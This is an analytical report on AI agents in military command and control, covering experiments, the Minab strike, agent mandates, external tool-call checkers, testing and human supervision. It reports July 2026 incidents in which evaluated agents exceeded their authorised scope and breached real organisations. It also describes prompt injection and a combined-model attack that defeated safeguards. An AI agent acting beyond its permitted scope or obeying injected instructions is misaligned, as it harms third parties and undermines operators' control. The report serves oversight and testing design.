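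A count of targets struck presumably includes the elementary school in Minab, where two American missiles killed more than 150 people on the first day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force's 2025 DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments come closer to a measurement. The first took place in Las Vegas in April, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times as fast without increasing mistakes.

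In DASH-2, held in the summer, six company teams and one military team watched crews work without machine help, then had two weeks to build tools for choosing the best weapon system against an identified target. DASH-3, in September, added Canadian and British operators and more complicated plans that had to account for fuel, routes, timing and risk. The DASH-2 figures come from the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The DASH-3 figures come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account.

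| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
| People's speed | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Software's speed | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| People's workable plans | No figure given | 48% |
| Software's workable plans | 70% for one tool, "on par" with people overall | 97% for the best tool |

Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the machine-generated plans in DASH-2 would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the enthusiastic official press release issued a few days earlier.

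The 97% in DASH-3 is impressive, but it is the result for the best of seven teams' tools, compared with typical human performance. Henley does not give the number of plans or explain who judged them. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so operators introduced closed airfields and delays by hand, and the experiment only partly tested the kind of error that Claude had described. The human result is odd too, because either trained crews write plans that fail half the time or the scenario was unusually hard for them.

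The time the software saves depends on how people use its plans. Suppose an officer needs two minutes to check a plan. Checking all ten from DASH-2 would take 20 minutes, longer than the crew took to write three. But if the commander needs only one workable plan and the officer can recognise it, she can stop at the first one she finds. If 70% of the plans are valid, she will check 1.4 on average, which takes about three minutes. One lieutenant in DASH-3 called some of the output "80% solutions" and a good starting point, and the tools seem most useful for producing plans that people then improve.

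### Two games at the Army War College

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe what can happen when a staff starts from a machine's plan. In a wargame on 18 July 2025, one team of officers on a course for theatre-level staffs could use Donovan, a planning assistant that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged its use at first. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked it for a solution and got a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the flaw after thirty minutes, yet one of them still deferred to the plan and said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

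In the second exercise, on 1 July, Army strategists in training had to propose a response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the machine's first recommendation. But neither they nor the machine brought up Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention but the lead facilitator considered important. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models cannot reason about situations without precedent. The exercise only weakly supports this, because the students missed Taiwan too, and the facilitator had the advantage of seeing earlier classes.

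Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They report no score for a team without the assistant, and newer models may check resources better. The first game still suggests that a staff can lose time defending a bad first draft, and DASH did not measure that time.

### Conversations that disappear

In a conventional staff, an analyst who passes a target to the operations section has to explain it to someone with different concerns. Before Maven replaced the older systems, people moved detections between them by hand, Stanley said in March 2026 remarks quoted by CSIS. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, estimates that analysts once spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Removing the handovers saves time, but each one also gave another person the chance to notice a mistake.

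Suppose a target list contains 100 outdated entries and four people handle it in turn. If each notices 30% of those remaining, 24 are left. With only one person, 70 are left. An agent could make up for the three missing people by catching about two thirds of those 70, but only if somebody gave it that job.

The school struck at Minab stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that identifying such deficiencies was not its responsibility and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company built tools to look for them. Officials who anonymously described the internal investigation to the Los Angeles Times also blamed the rush to finalise targets and cuts in civilian-protection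 staff, who never reviewed the site. The Pentagon has not released its report.

Part of the failure predates any software agent. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed but recorded this in a system not connected to the targeting database, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Better-connected software might have brought the note to the people who needed it.

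The case fits the three dimensions that Alberts and Hayes use to describe command and control: the allocation of decision rights, patterns of interaction and the distribution of information. By relying on Maven, the staff gave the software the right to decide whether a record was still good enough to act on, although its developers had not built it to do so. The review by civilian-protection staff that would have tested the record did not take place. The only person known to have had the right information was an analyst whom the planners never heard from.

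The distribution of information may shift further. According to Tom's Hardware, Whitworth planned for Maven to start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. A commander who doubted such a report would have no analyst to call. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson thinks the ability to verify or cross-check is already eroding because the process moves so fast. Conversation does not always catch errors, though. On the *Vincennes*, people repeated the false F-14 label until it had spread from one console to the admiral.

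### Smaller staffs or a longer reach

Supporters of agents expect them to make headquarters smaller and harder to hit. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, written by a scholar and Army reserve officer, argues that staffs have grown since Napoleon but changed little in form, and that their large command posts are now easy targets for missiles and drones, as Russia's have been in Ukraine. A few people could run several planning groups at once if agents merged intelligence and drafted plans. The writer's team at CSIS compared staff designs in three scenarios, including a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The design that scored best kept people in the loop and had them continuously revise the plan with agents, though the article does not explain how the team scored the designs.

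Agents could also give subordinates more initiative. DefenseScoop reports that an intelligence battalion of the 82nd Airborne Division has built its own AI tools in Maven to reduce staff work. However, these tools collect data on personnel and equipment, which is a more limited task than deciding how to fight.

But the same connections also let senior commanders intervene in their subordinates' decisions. Stanley lists as an achievement a "single-pane-of-glass" that everyone from the forward operator to the President can share. A general who sees the six trucks at the river can phone the brigade and tell it where to put its reserve. Wilcox and Metcalf fear for mission command, the American doctrine under which commanders set the intent and trust subordinates to choose how to fulfil it. Subordinates who expect a call from above may wait for it, and so have little practice in deciding alone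 if the enemy jams the network.

Neither those who expect agents to centralise command nor those who expect them to decentralise it have evidence from a headquarters that has used agents for long. A small staff does not guarantee decentralisation, because good software could let a general with 20 people direct battalions that the staff could not have managed before. The outcome probably depends more on rules about who may intervene, and when, than on the software.

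Dependence on one supplier is another form of centralisation. Anthropic's models provided Maven's language functions until the company and the Pentagon fell out over permitted uses early in 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models within six months, but analysts estimated that removing them from classified networks could take up to 18 months, according to Tom's Hardware. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and promised not to let this happen again. Using several language models would not remove the dependence on Palantir, which integrates the whole platform. If the brigade and the general both rely on that platform, the general cannot use the brigade's picture to check his own.

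Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, object to agents as "primary drivers" of command and control. They argue that an agent can exceed the commander's intent when it does something nobody programmed or anticipated, which they call "insubordination by algorithm". A supporter could reply that mission command welcomes unexpected actions from a lieutenant, but a lieutenant shares the commander's training and can answer for the choice. Annett and Giordano want systems that support human judgement within clear limits. They argue from principle and report no trial.

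### When speed helps

Speed matters most against targets that move. Suppose a rocket launcher stays in place for 60 minutes after firing. The headquarters needs 40 minutes to identify it, 30 to check for civilians and approve a strike, and 50 for an aircraft to arrive. If an agent cuts identification to ten seconds, the total falls from 120 minutes to about 80, and the launcher still escapes. If the aircraft is only five minutes away, the total falls from 75 minutes to about 35, and the aircraft arrives before the launcher leaves.

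The slowest step is often one that agents do not speed up. In 2024, Whitworth compared his agency's difficulty in sending imagery with a phone struggling to handle a large photo (Breaking Defense, 2024). By May 2026, Stanley's biggest fear was a shortage of computing power. Legal review can also be the slowest step. If an agent proposes 1,000 targets an hour and lawyers can review 40, the backlog grows by 960 an hour until someone discards proposals, hires more lawyers or shortens the review.

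A faster staff does not ensure that strikes serve a purpose. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, says that leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Almost nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

If software drafts a plan in one minute instead of 19, the staff can also use the 18 minutes saved to look for flaws in it. The investigators' account of Minab suggests that the opposite happened there.

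The danger grows when both sides respond quickly. Suppose two hostile headquarters each need six hours to notice a change in the other's forces and respond. Ten moves take 60 hours, long enough for ministers to talk. If agents cut each response to five minutes, ten moves take 50 minutes, which may leave ministers too little time to talk even if every response is reasonable. Annett and Giordano warn of such loops and argue that human commanders are valuable partly because they can change the pace. Fear of acting too late adds to the pressure, because a commander who expects an attack within minutes has less reason to wait for a second report.

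Faster sensing could give leaders more time to hold back. If agents detect preparations for an attack two hours earlier and the response timetable stays the same, leaders gain two hours to decide. In June 2019, President Trump called off a strike on Iran. An automatic strike would have been over before he could stop it. A headquarters could therefore impose a minimum wait before any move that the other side might take for the start of an attack, and accept that some launchers will escape during the wait.

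## Setting an agent's limits and testing it against them

A headquarters can limit its software by requiring a wait before a provocative move. An agent needs several more limits, and somebody has to write them down before it starts work. Otherwise testers cannot tell a failure from an unexpected but permitted choice.

### Writing a mandate

The staff can put an agent's limits into a mandate of about a page. For the agent that schedules drones at the river, it might look like this:

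| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Schedule two drones to find out whether the enemy can bridge the river within 48 hours |
| Sources and tools | May read the radar database, weather reports and drone status, and may change flights within the sector |
| Needs approval | Any flight within 10 km of the border, or taking a drone away from a unit under fire |
| Stop and ask | Fuel data are over 30 minutes old, or two sensors contradict each other twice about one object |
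| Communications fail | Finish the approved flight, accept no new requests, return to base |
| Expires | After 14 days, or earlier if the commander's question changes or someone connects a new data source |
| Owner | The collection manager, by name, with a named deputy |

An agent's list of tools matters more than the description of its task, because the agent can do whatever its tools allow. The safest approach is to start with no tools and add one only when the agent cannot do its task without it.

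Conditions for stopping should be ones that software can observe without relying on the agent's judgement, such as the age of the fuel data. "Ask if unsure" relies on the agent's estimate of its own confidence, which may be wrong in exactly the cases where an officer should step in.

How an agent should behave when it loses communications depends on its task. A drone can finish a flight that an officer has already approved. An access agent that cannot reach the current release list should refuse all requests except those for the few facts that officers have approved for emergencies. A fusion agent should increase the uncertainty of its tracks and mark them as old. A filtering agent can keep using the last questions it received if it tells readers how old those questions are.

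Richard and colleagues recommend setting expiry conditions and assigning an owner for any uncertainty that tests cannot remove. When an agent's mandate expires, it would be better for the agent to only make proposals until the owner renews the mandate, because switching itself off during a battle could do more harm than continuing under an outdated mandate. The owner needs the authority to switch the agent off and the time to read its log. If the owner moves to another post, the agent should again only make proposals until her successor signs the mandate.

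### How much to delegate

Four criteria help determine what an agent may do without approval: whether people can undo the action, how much time there is, whether errors are visible, and how much harm the worst error would do.

| Task | Can people undo it? | Time available | Are errors visible? | Worst error | Reasonable delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Yes, if the archive keeps every report | Minutes to hours | False alarms are, lost reports hardly | The staff misses signs of an attack | Agent ranks and hides reports but deletes none |
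| Fusion | Tracks yes, decisions based on them often not | Seconds for aircraft, hours for trucks | Split tracks often are, false mergers hardly | A civilian aircraft appears as hostile | Agent updates positions, a person confirms hostile identities |
| Access | Refusals yes, releases no | Usually hours, seconds in an emergency | Only on review, and leaks are rare | The enemy learns a source or a plan | Agent handles routine requests, an officer decides on new partners |
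| Sensor tasking | Later looks yes, a missed look no | Seconds to hours | Hardly, because nobody sees what a sensor missed | A flight provokes an attack | Agent schedules flights inside an approved area |

Actions within each task differ on the criteria for delegation, so it makes more sense to delegate single actions than whole tasks. Refusing a document and releasing it are both access decisions, but only the refusal can be reversed. The criteria can also conflict. When an aircraft approaches a ship, there is little time to identify it, which favours delegation, but the harm from the worst possible error is a reason against it. Lack of time seems to justify approving a few narrow actions in advance, but not approving everything.

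The staff can estimate how much work approval takes for each error it prevents. Suppose the agent proposes a wrong flight once in 500 times, an officer catches half of these errors, and each approval takes three minutes. Preventing one wrong flight then takes 1,000 approvals, or 50 hours of work. That is a small amount of work to prevent a flight that might start a border incident, but a lot to prevent an unnecessary look at a culvert.

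### Enforcing limits outside the model

The simplest way to give an LLM agent its mandate is to put it in the model's instructions. But the model may fail to apply a limit, misinterpret it, or instead follow an instruction hidden in a report (prompt injection). A limit enforced outside the model still holds in all three cases.

Software can enforce an agent's limits because a language model cannot move a drone by itself. The model produces a tool call, a structured request such as "drone 2, grid square 4417, 18:00", and ordinary software carries it out. A checker between the two compares each call with a list of rules. *Agentao* (2026) describes a design for such a system, in which the checker allows the call, denies it, or asks a person. The strictest safety rules come first, so a broad permission further down the list cannot override them.

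*LEANGUARD* (2026) compares agents with and without a checker that refuses forbidden calls. The developers wrote the checker's rules in a language for mathematical proofs and proved that it decides as the rules specify. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, agents running on five small and medium-sized models made at least 33 forbidden calls without the checker and none with it. When each refusal came with the broken rule and a hint, the agents completed about as many tasks as before. In a second benchmark, the checker cut the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%.

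The zero shows that the checker enforced its rules, but not that they were the right rules. The attacks that still succeeded presumably used calls that the rules allowed. At the river, a rule against crossing the border would not stop a pointless flight to the south.

The wording of a rule determines what happens when information is missing. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, distinguishes prohibitions from preconditions. If the rule is "do not fly in a closed area" and the list of closed areas fails to load, the checker finds no closed area and allows the flight. With the precondition "fly only if today's list shows the area as open", the same failure blocks it. *NOMOS* therefore favours preconditions wherever an action needs authorisation. Each approval also covers only one attempt, so an agent whose approved flight fails has to ask again. This makes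 sense at a border, where the situation may have changed in the meantime.

Rules can also cover the order of steps. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) gives the example of forbidding a call unless the agent has first verified the user's identity. A headquarters could require the drone agent to look up airspace restrictions before every flight request.

Somebody has to translate the mandate into such rules. *Sapien* (2026) uses a language model to write a new policy for each task before the agent starts work. This saves labour, but the model could misread the task, so an officer should compare the rules with the mandate. *NOMOS* makes the comparison easier because it stores the original sentence with each rule.

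*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that short checks can raise the share of tasks an agent completes, because they stop wrong database changes that would make the rest of the task impossible. An agent that overwrote tomorrow's drone schedule by mistake would be making a similar error.

A checker is most useful for access and sensor tasking, where the dangerous step is a distinct action. It is less useful for filtering, because an agent that ranks an important report too low takes no forbidden action. Software can check that every report containing the word "bridging" appears on the list, but it cannot check a rule like "show whatever matters". Richard and colleagues think formal rules are better suited to setting a mission's limits than to defining its goal, because a goal stated in ordinary language is too imprecise for a program to prove.

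### The incidents of July 2026

Two AI developers found in the summer of 2026 that their agents had exceeded their authorised scope. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of the agents' hacking skills, as OpenAI reported on 21 July in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Richard and colleagues treat both disclosures as signs that AI testing in general remains largely improvised.

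These agents were taking hacking tests, so an agent that schedules drones is probably less likely to attack another organisation's computers. But the incidents show that technical limits can fail if nobody tests them. Isolation did not keep OpenAI's agents apart, and a misconfiguration let Anthropic's evaluations reach real systems. A headquarters should therefore test its checker separately from the agent. Testers can send the checker forbidden calls without using a language model, and cut its connection to the airspace list to see whether it then blocks flights.

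### What established tests assume

Richard and colleagues examined whether existing test methods can justify confidence in agents that work in command and control. They screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 test practices. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these practices rely on. They also searched the research literature for newer methods and interviewed about a dozen experts.

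Richard and colleagues argue that confidence in a system requires a claim about it, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose testers claim that the drone agent schedules flights safely and have 200 successful trials as evidence. The argument is that the agent will behave in service as it did in the trials. Richard and colleagues conclude that agents weaken this argument, even if the trials were done well, because agents weaken all eight assumptions.

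| Assumption | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and try one example from each | Moving a repair unit and moving the unit that protects the main attack both count as "reassign a unit" |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses its sources while it runs |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | The agent can gain tools, databases and helper agents after approval |
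| Repeated trials come from one stable process | Each step shapes the next, so two staffs with the same problem get different plans |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour while the software stays the same |
| The objective is fixed | The agent reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Sound plans for supply, strikes and reconnaissance may rest on different timetables |
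| A person can supervise the system | The agent may act too fast, or change too much, for anyone to follow |

The sixth assumption is especially awkward for testers. An agent may move reconnaissance south because new intelligence points there or because it has misunderstood the commander's intent, and the order looks the same either way. If the mandate requires the agent to record which report led to each change of priority, a tester can at least check whether that report justified the change.

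Agents that rarely fail individually can fail much more often when combined. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment with two language models that each complied with fewer than 3% of malicious requests. An attacker who combined them obtained unsafe results 43% of the time. Because this was a deliberate attack on two models, the figure is weak evidence of how often a staff's agents would fail together, but it is a good reason to test them as a group.

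### Claims that remain supportable

Richard and colleagues say there is no support in the public record for a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in command and control". From the first seven assumptions they derive ten narrower claims, which they think could be supported if the methods behind them mature. The most concrete of these concern the agent's role, how it reaches an answer, the rules it cannot break and how much it varies between runs.

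One way to bound the agent's role is to borrow from the car industry, which declares the roads, weather and speeds for which an automated car is designed and then tests samples from that range. An agent's mandate can likewise declare the range of situations it is designed to handle. Testers could then draw situations from the river sector by day and night, with one or two drones, and with good and bad data. Unlike road conditions, however, an enemy will look for situations outside the declared range.

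Testers also have to judge the steps an agent took, not just its final answer. An agent might correctly report six trucks after reading a file it had no permission to open, and a test that checks only the count would pass it. Reading through the steps of every run takes a lot of time, so some developers use a second language model as a judge. Richard and colleagues report that no judge did well on all types of task in the first benchmark of its kind. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues consider these judges suitable for finding cases that people should examine, but not for certification.

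The claim about fixed rules depends on checkers like those described above. To measure variation, testers run the agent repeatedly with the same model, tools and starting memory, and record how much the results differ.

The study uses public documents, so classified programmes or informal practice on test ranges may already have solved some of the problems. Richard and colleagues chose their interviewees through personal contacts. They mostly inferred the weaknesses from how agents and tests work, and ran no trials. Many of the newer methods come from preprints, and nobody has tried them in command and control. The team left the eighth assumption, human supervision, largely for later research. The study therefore cannot show that any particular military agent is unsafe, but it does suggest what a buyer should ask the supplier to prove.

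### Fifty steps at 99%

Long tasks make high reliability difficult. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it completes 50 steps without an error in

0.99⁵⁰ = 60.5%

of runs. To reach 99% for the whole task, it could make only about one error in 5,000 steps. Catching errors along the way is probably easier. If a check after each step finds and repairs 80% of them, the share of runs without a remaining error rises to 90.5%.

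Real errors are rarely independent. If one mistake makes the next more likely, errors concentrate in fewer runs. For the same average reliability per step, more runs finish without any error, but the others contain more errors. Testers should therefore measure how often whole runs fail instead of multiplying the reliability of single steps.

Trials also need many runs. An agent that succeeds 60.5% of the time will pass a single demonstration more often than not. If an agent succeeds in 12 of 20 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be between 39% and 78%. With 120 successes in 200 runs, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%. By the 3/n bound, even 300 runs without a failure only put the failure rate below 1%. This is one reason to enforce the most important limits outside the model instead of relying on trials to show that the agent stays within them.

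### Why test results age

Testers usually repeat their tests when the software changes, but an agent's stored notes can also change its behaviour. Suppose testers approve the drone agent on 1 March with an empty memory. By June it has stored 2,000 notes, including "the engineers' requests can usually wait", which was true in April, so it now serves the engineers last. The model, the tools and the version number have not changed, so nothing triggers a new test, even though the March results no longer describe how the agent behaves.

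Freezing the memory would keep the old results valid, but the agent would lose what it had learned about the sector. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent as approved and regularly running samples of live inputs through both versions. Suppose the staff does this with 200 situations. Two runs of the frozen copy choose different flights in 16 of them, which is the normal variation. The agent in service differs from the frozen copy in 40, which is too many to put down to chance, so its behaviour has probably changed.

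The comparison does not show which version is better. The agent may have learned something useful about the river, while the frozen copy still schedules flights for conditions in March. People have to look at the cases where the two differ. They can also remove groups of notes and repeat the runs to find which groups caused the change. Deleting a bad note is not always enough, because the agent may have copied it into summaries or passed it to helper agents.

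Staff can also monitor the agent's behaviour continuously, but they need a fixed baseline. A monitor that compares each week with the previous one and raises an alarm at a change of three percentage points would miss a decline of one point a week, which would add up to 26 points in half a year.

Approval therefore has to continue while the agent is in service. Richard and colleagues, drawing on aviation and nuclear power, suggest that some changes in behaviour could automatically reopen it. They add that nobody yet knows how large a change should do so. For now, a headquarters could choose a cautious threshold and adjust it with experience.

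Fielding the agent in stages limits the damage from faults that tests missed. For the first two weeks, the drone agent could produce a schedule that nobody flies, and the collection manager could compare it with her own. Next, she could use the agent's schedule as a draft. The agent would change flights itself only after that, starting in one quiet part of the sector. The first stage can't reveal every fault, because while the drones fly the manager's schedule, the agent never receives the reports that its own choices would have produced. Feedback loops like the one that sent every look to the eastern valley can appear only once the agent controls some flights, so it should be monitored most closely then.

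### What current guidance requires

The Department of War has promised to test Agent Network throughout development and fielding, which suits an agent with a memory. But its announcement does not specify a test, a pass mark or anyone who could stop the project, and the department also promises delivery on "aggressive timelines".

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the US Department of Defense's rules for operational testing of military AI. Several of its requirements fit agents well. Testers must use some data that the developers have never seen, examine how the AI works with its operators, and keep testing once the system is in use. They must also describe any new behaviour that develops as a system learns from its inputs. But the December 2024 version excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. If Agent Network's agents are built on language models,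 as seems likely, that version does not apply to the part that does the planning.

In 2025 the department also issued guidebooks for testing during development, including the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025). A briefing by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, explains that guidebooks advise on how to test, while manuals set out what is required.

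There is political pressure to test less. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that in January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth counted test and evaluation among the barriers that the department would treat as "operational risks". A special team may waive any requirement not set by statute. The manual cites several statutes as the basis for the test director's role, so the team could not drop all operational testing, but it is unclear how much it could drop. Hegseth also ordered measures of "deployment velocity" for the department's main AI projects. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department now measures success by how fast it adopts AI instead of how well the AI works. Accuracy scores are not enough either, because technical measures may not match performance in operations,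 as the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) points out.

Britain is still working out its approach. The Ministry of Defence's *Future Advantage Through Evaluation (FATE)* (2024), last updated in January 2026, explains why testing has to change. It offers its plans for consultation, "without prejudice or commitment", so it does not set a standard that an agent has to meet.

For NATO, Richard and colleagues use a code of best practice for assessing command and control to judge effects on a headquarters, such as whether decisions come in time and whether different units share the same picture. These measures are sensible, but a tester can't work out from them how many times to run an agent. Across the American, British and NATO practices they collected, monitoring mostly tracks changes in the data a system receives, and testers repeat tests after declared software releases. Neither would reliably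 reveal the drone agent's change between March and June.

### The case against waiting

Delaying an agent to test it can also lead to deaths. Andrew Caldwell, who heads research and testing at the British defence ministry, told a workshop reported by DSEI, a London arms fair, that Ukraine shows there may be only "weeks or months" to bring a technology into service. Suppose an agent that finds rocket launchers sooner would save one life a week. Twelve weeks of testing would then lead to 12 more deaths. If the agent might have a fault that would kill 200 people, the tests are worth the delay only if they have more than a 6% chance of finding and preventing it. Under these assumptions, a short test that finds most serious faults may be better than a long one that finds nearly all. Fielding the agent in stages reduces the harm from delay further, because analysts can follow up its suggestions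 while testing continues.

Supporters of faster fielding can also object that nobody tests human staffs this strictly. Watch officers do not have to work through 300 recorded nights before their first shift, and the human crews in the DASH-3 experiment produced workable plans only 48% of the time, so it is fair not to demand perfection from an agent. But officers do go through courses, exercises and years of supervised work, and one officer's blind spot is not repeated in every headquarters at once, as an agent's can be.

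Testers should compare the agent with the staff it would replace, using the same material. For a filter, analysts could read the 100 planted reports used to test it. If they miss 20 and the agent misses ten, keeping the agent out of service would mean missing more reports. The staff should still check which reports each missed. Ten unrelated misses may be tolerable, but if all ten reports mention pontoons, the agent would probably miss reports of the next river crossing.

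## Supervising agents: what people can and cannot catch

In service, most agents will work under an officer who is supposed to notice their mistakes but can miss them. That officer may be in the loop, approving each action, or on the loop, watching and able to step in. Richard and colleagues warn against assuming that a system is under oversight just because an operator is present. Agents are opaque, change over time and delegate to other agents, so the operator's idea of what they are doing gradually becomes wrong.

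### Four things a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs an accurate understanding of what the agent is doing, enough time to check it, the authority to stop it, and a source of information the agent does not control.

Suppose a fusion agent wrongly merges two convoys into one track. The officer on watch reads the agent's explanation and compares it with the three attached reports. They match because the agent attached only reports that fit its conclusion. To notice the error, she would need a fourth report that the agent left out, or a radar display that it had not processed. Without them, she can still catch an impossible speed or a claim that its source does not support, but she cannot tell when a consistent account is wrong.

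A headquarters that delegates filtering and fusion to agents can lose its independent source of information without anyone deciding to give it up. The raw messages stay in the archive, but the analysts who used to read them move to other work.

An officer can also have formal authority to stop an item but little freedom to use it in practice. If she has to justify every stop to a general but never has to justify an approval, she will probably approve doubtful items.

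### Ninety seconds per item

Suppose an agent sends 120 items an hour to three officers, and checking each one properly takes two minutes. The checks would take 240 minutes, but the officers have only 180 minutes between them each hour. They can spend 90 seconds on each item, or check 90 items properly and let the other 30 through unchecked.

The better choice depends on how many more errors officers miss when they hurry. If six of the 120 items are wrong and a two-minute check catches 80% of errors, officers who check 90 items at random will catch an average of 3.6 errors an hour. Checking all 120 for 90 seconds each is better only if the shorter check still catches more than 60% of errors. That is plausible for a mistyped grid reference, but doubtful for an identification that requires opening the original video. Officers could instead skip the items that matter least, but if they choose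 using the agent's own confidence ratings, they will miss errors in the items it rated with high confidence.

A fourth officer would bring the available time to 240 minutes, leaving no slack for a phone call or for ten items arriving at once. With five officers, the checks would take 80% of their time. The headquarters could also limit the agent to 90 items an hour, but this would slow it down.

When errors are rare, officers may conclude that checking is pointless. If one item in 500 is wrong and an officer checks 40 an hour, she comes across an error about once every 12.5 hours, so she can finish a shift without seeing one.

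### Automating information or automating decisions

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), reports the experiment closest to this work. Eighteen participants decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit. In one condition, software only organised the data. In three others, it also proposed answers, ranging from a list of options to a single recommendation. The software was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

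People worked faster with reliable automation than without it. At 80% reliability, the software's errors reduced participants' accuracy more when it proposed decisions than when it only organised information. At 60%, accuracy fell with both kinds of automation, and software that only organised information no longer had an advantage.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when the automation failed. This harm was most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) supports a similar division of work for pilots. When a computer found and identified the target but the pilot controlled weapon release,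 pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than under full automation. That is little evidence of whether they would have noticed a wrong identification.

It would be a mistake to cite these results as a reason to automate filtering and fusion completely, even though both belong to the early stages of the four-stage model. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's participants could still look at the map, and the researchers advised designers to let users inspect the raw data whenever decision automation might fail. An agent that selects the data prevents users from doing so, and the experiment did not test that condition.

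There is slight evidence that missing information does more harm than false alarms. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) gave controllers an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. Performance was somewhat worse when the aid missed conflicts than when it raised false alarms, but they describe the trend as marginal. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex workplace. A headquarters is such a workplace, so the results are better used to decide what to test there than to forecast error rates.

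### Following wrong advice

Automation bias, or relying on automation more than its accuracy warrants, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as can happen when a track is mislabeled. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as can happen when a filter wrongly drops a report.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation attributed to an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. After AI advice, the chance of changing the answer was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate background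 and 16% for those with the most. These figures include changes to the right answer, so they measure reliance rather than error.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the test with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
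| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimate for rounds in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The estimate in the bottom row is more relevant to a supervisor, because it covers only the rounds in which there was wrong advice to follow. On either measure, the cadets made this error less than half as often as the public. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the aid had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. In the experiment, this label had no connection with whether the advice was right, although relying on it would be sensible in real life. A watch officer, too, often has only the supplier's word that a product is well tested.

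Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups refused correct advice in about 45% of rounds. They describe this analysis as limited to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But it covers 516 cadet rounds, close to the total of about 524 easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice. The 45% may include many rounds in which the participant was already right and had no reason to change.

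The study's results are encouraging about training but do not prove that training caused the difference. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common, and the cadets may have differed from the public even before their training. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The study has a larger gap when applied to filtering, because its design could not measure errors of omission. Every participant saw the aircraft, but a commander with a filtering agent may never learn that there was something to identify.

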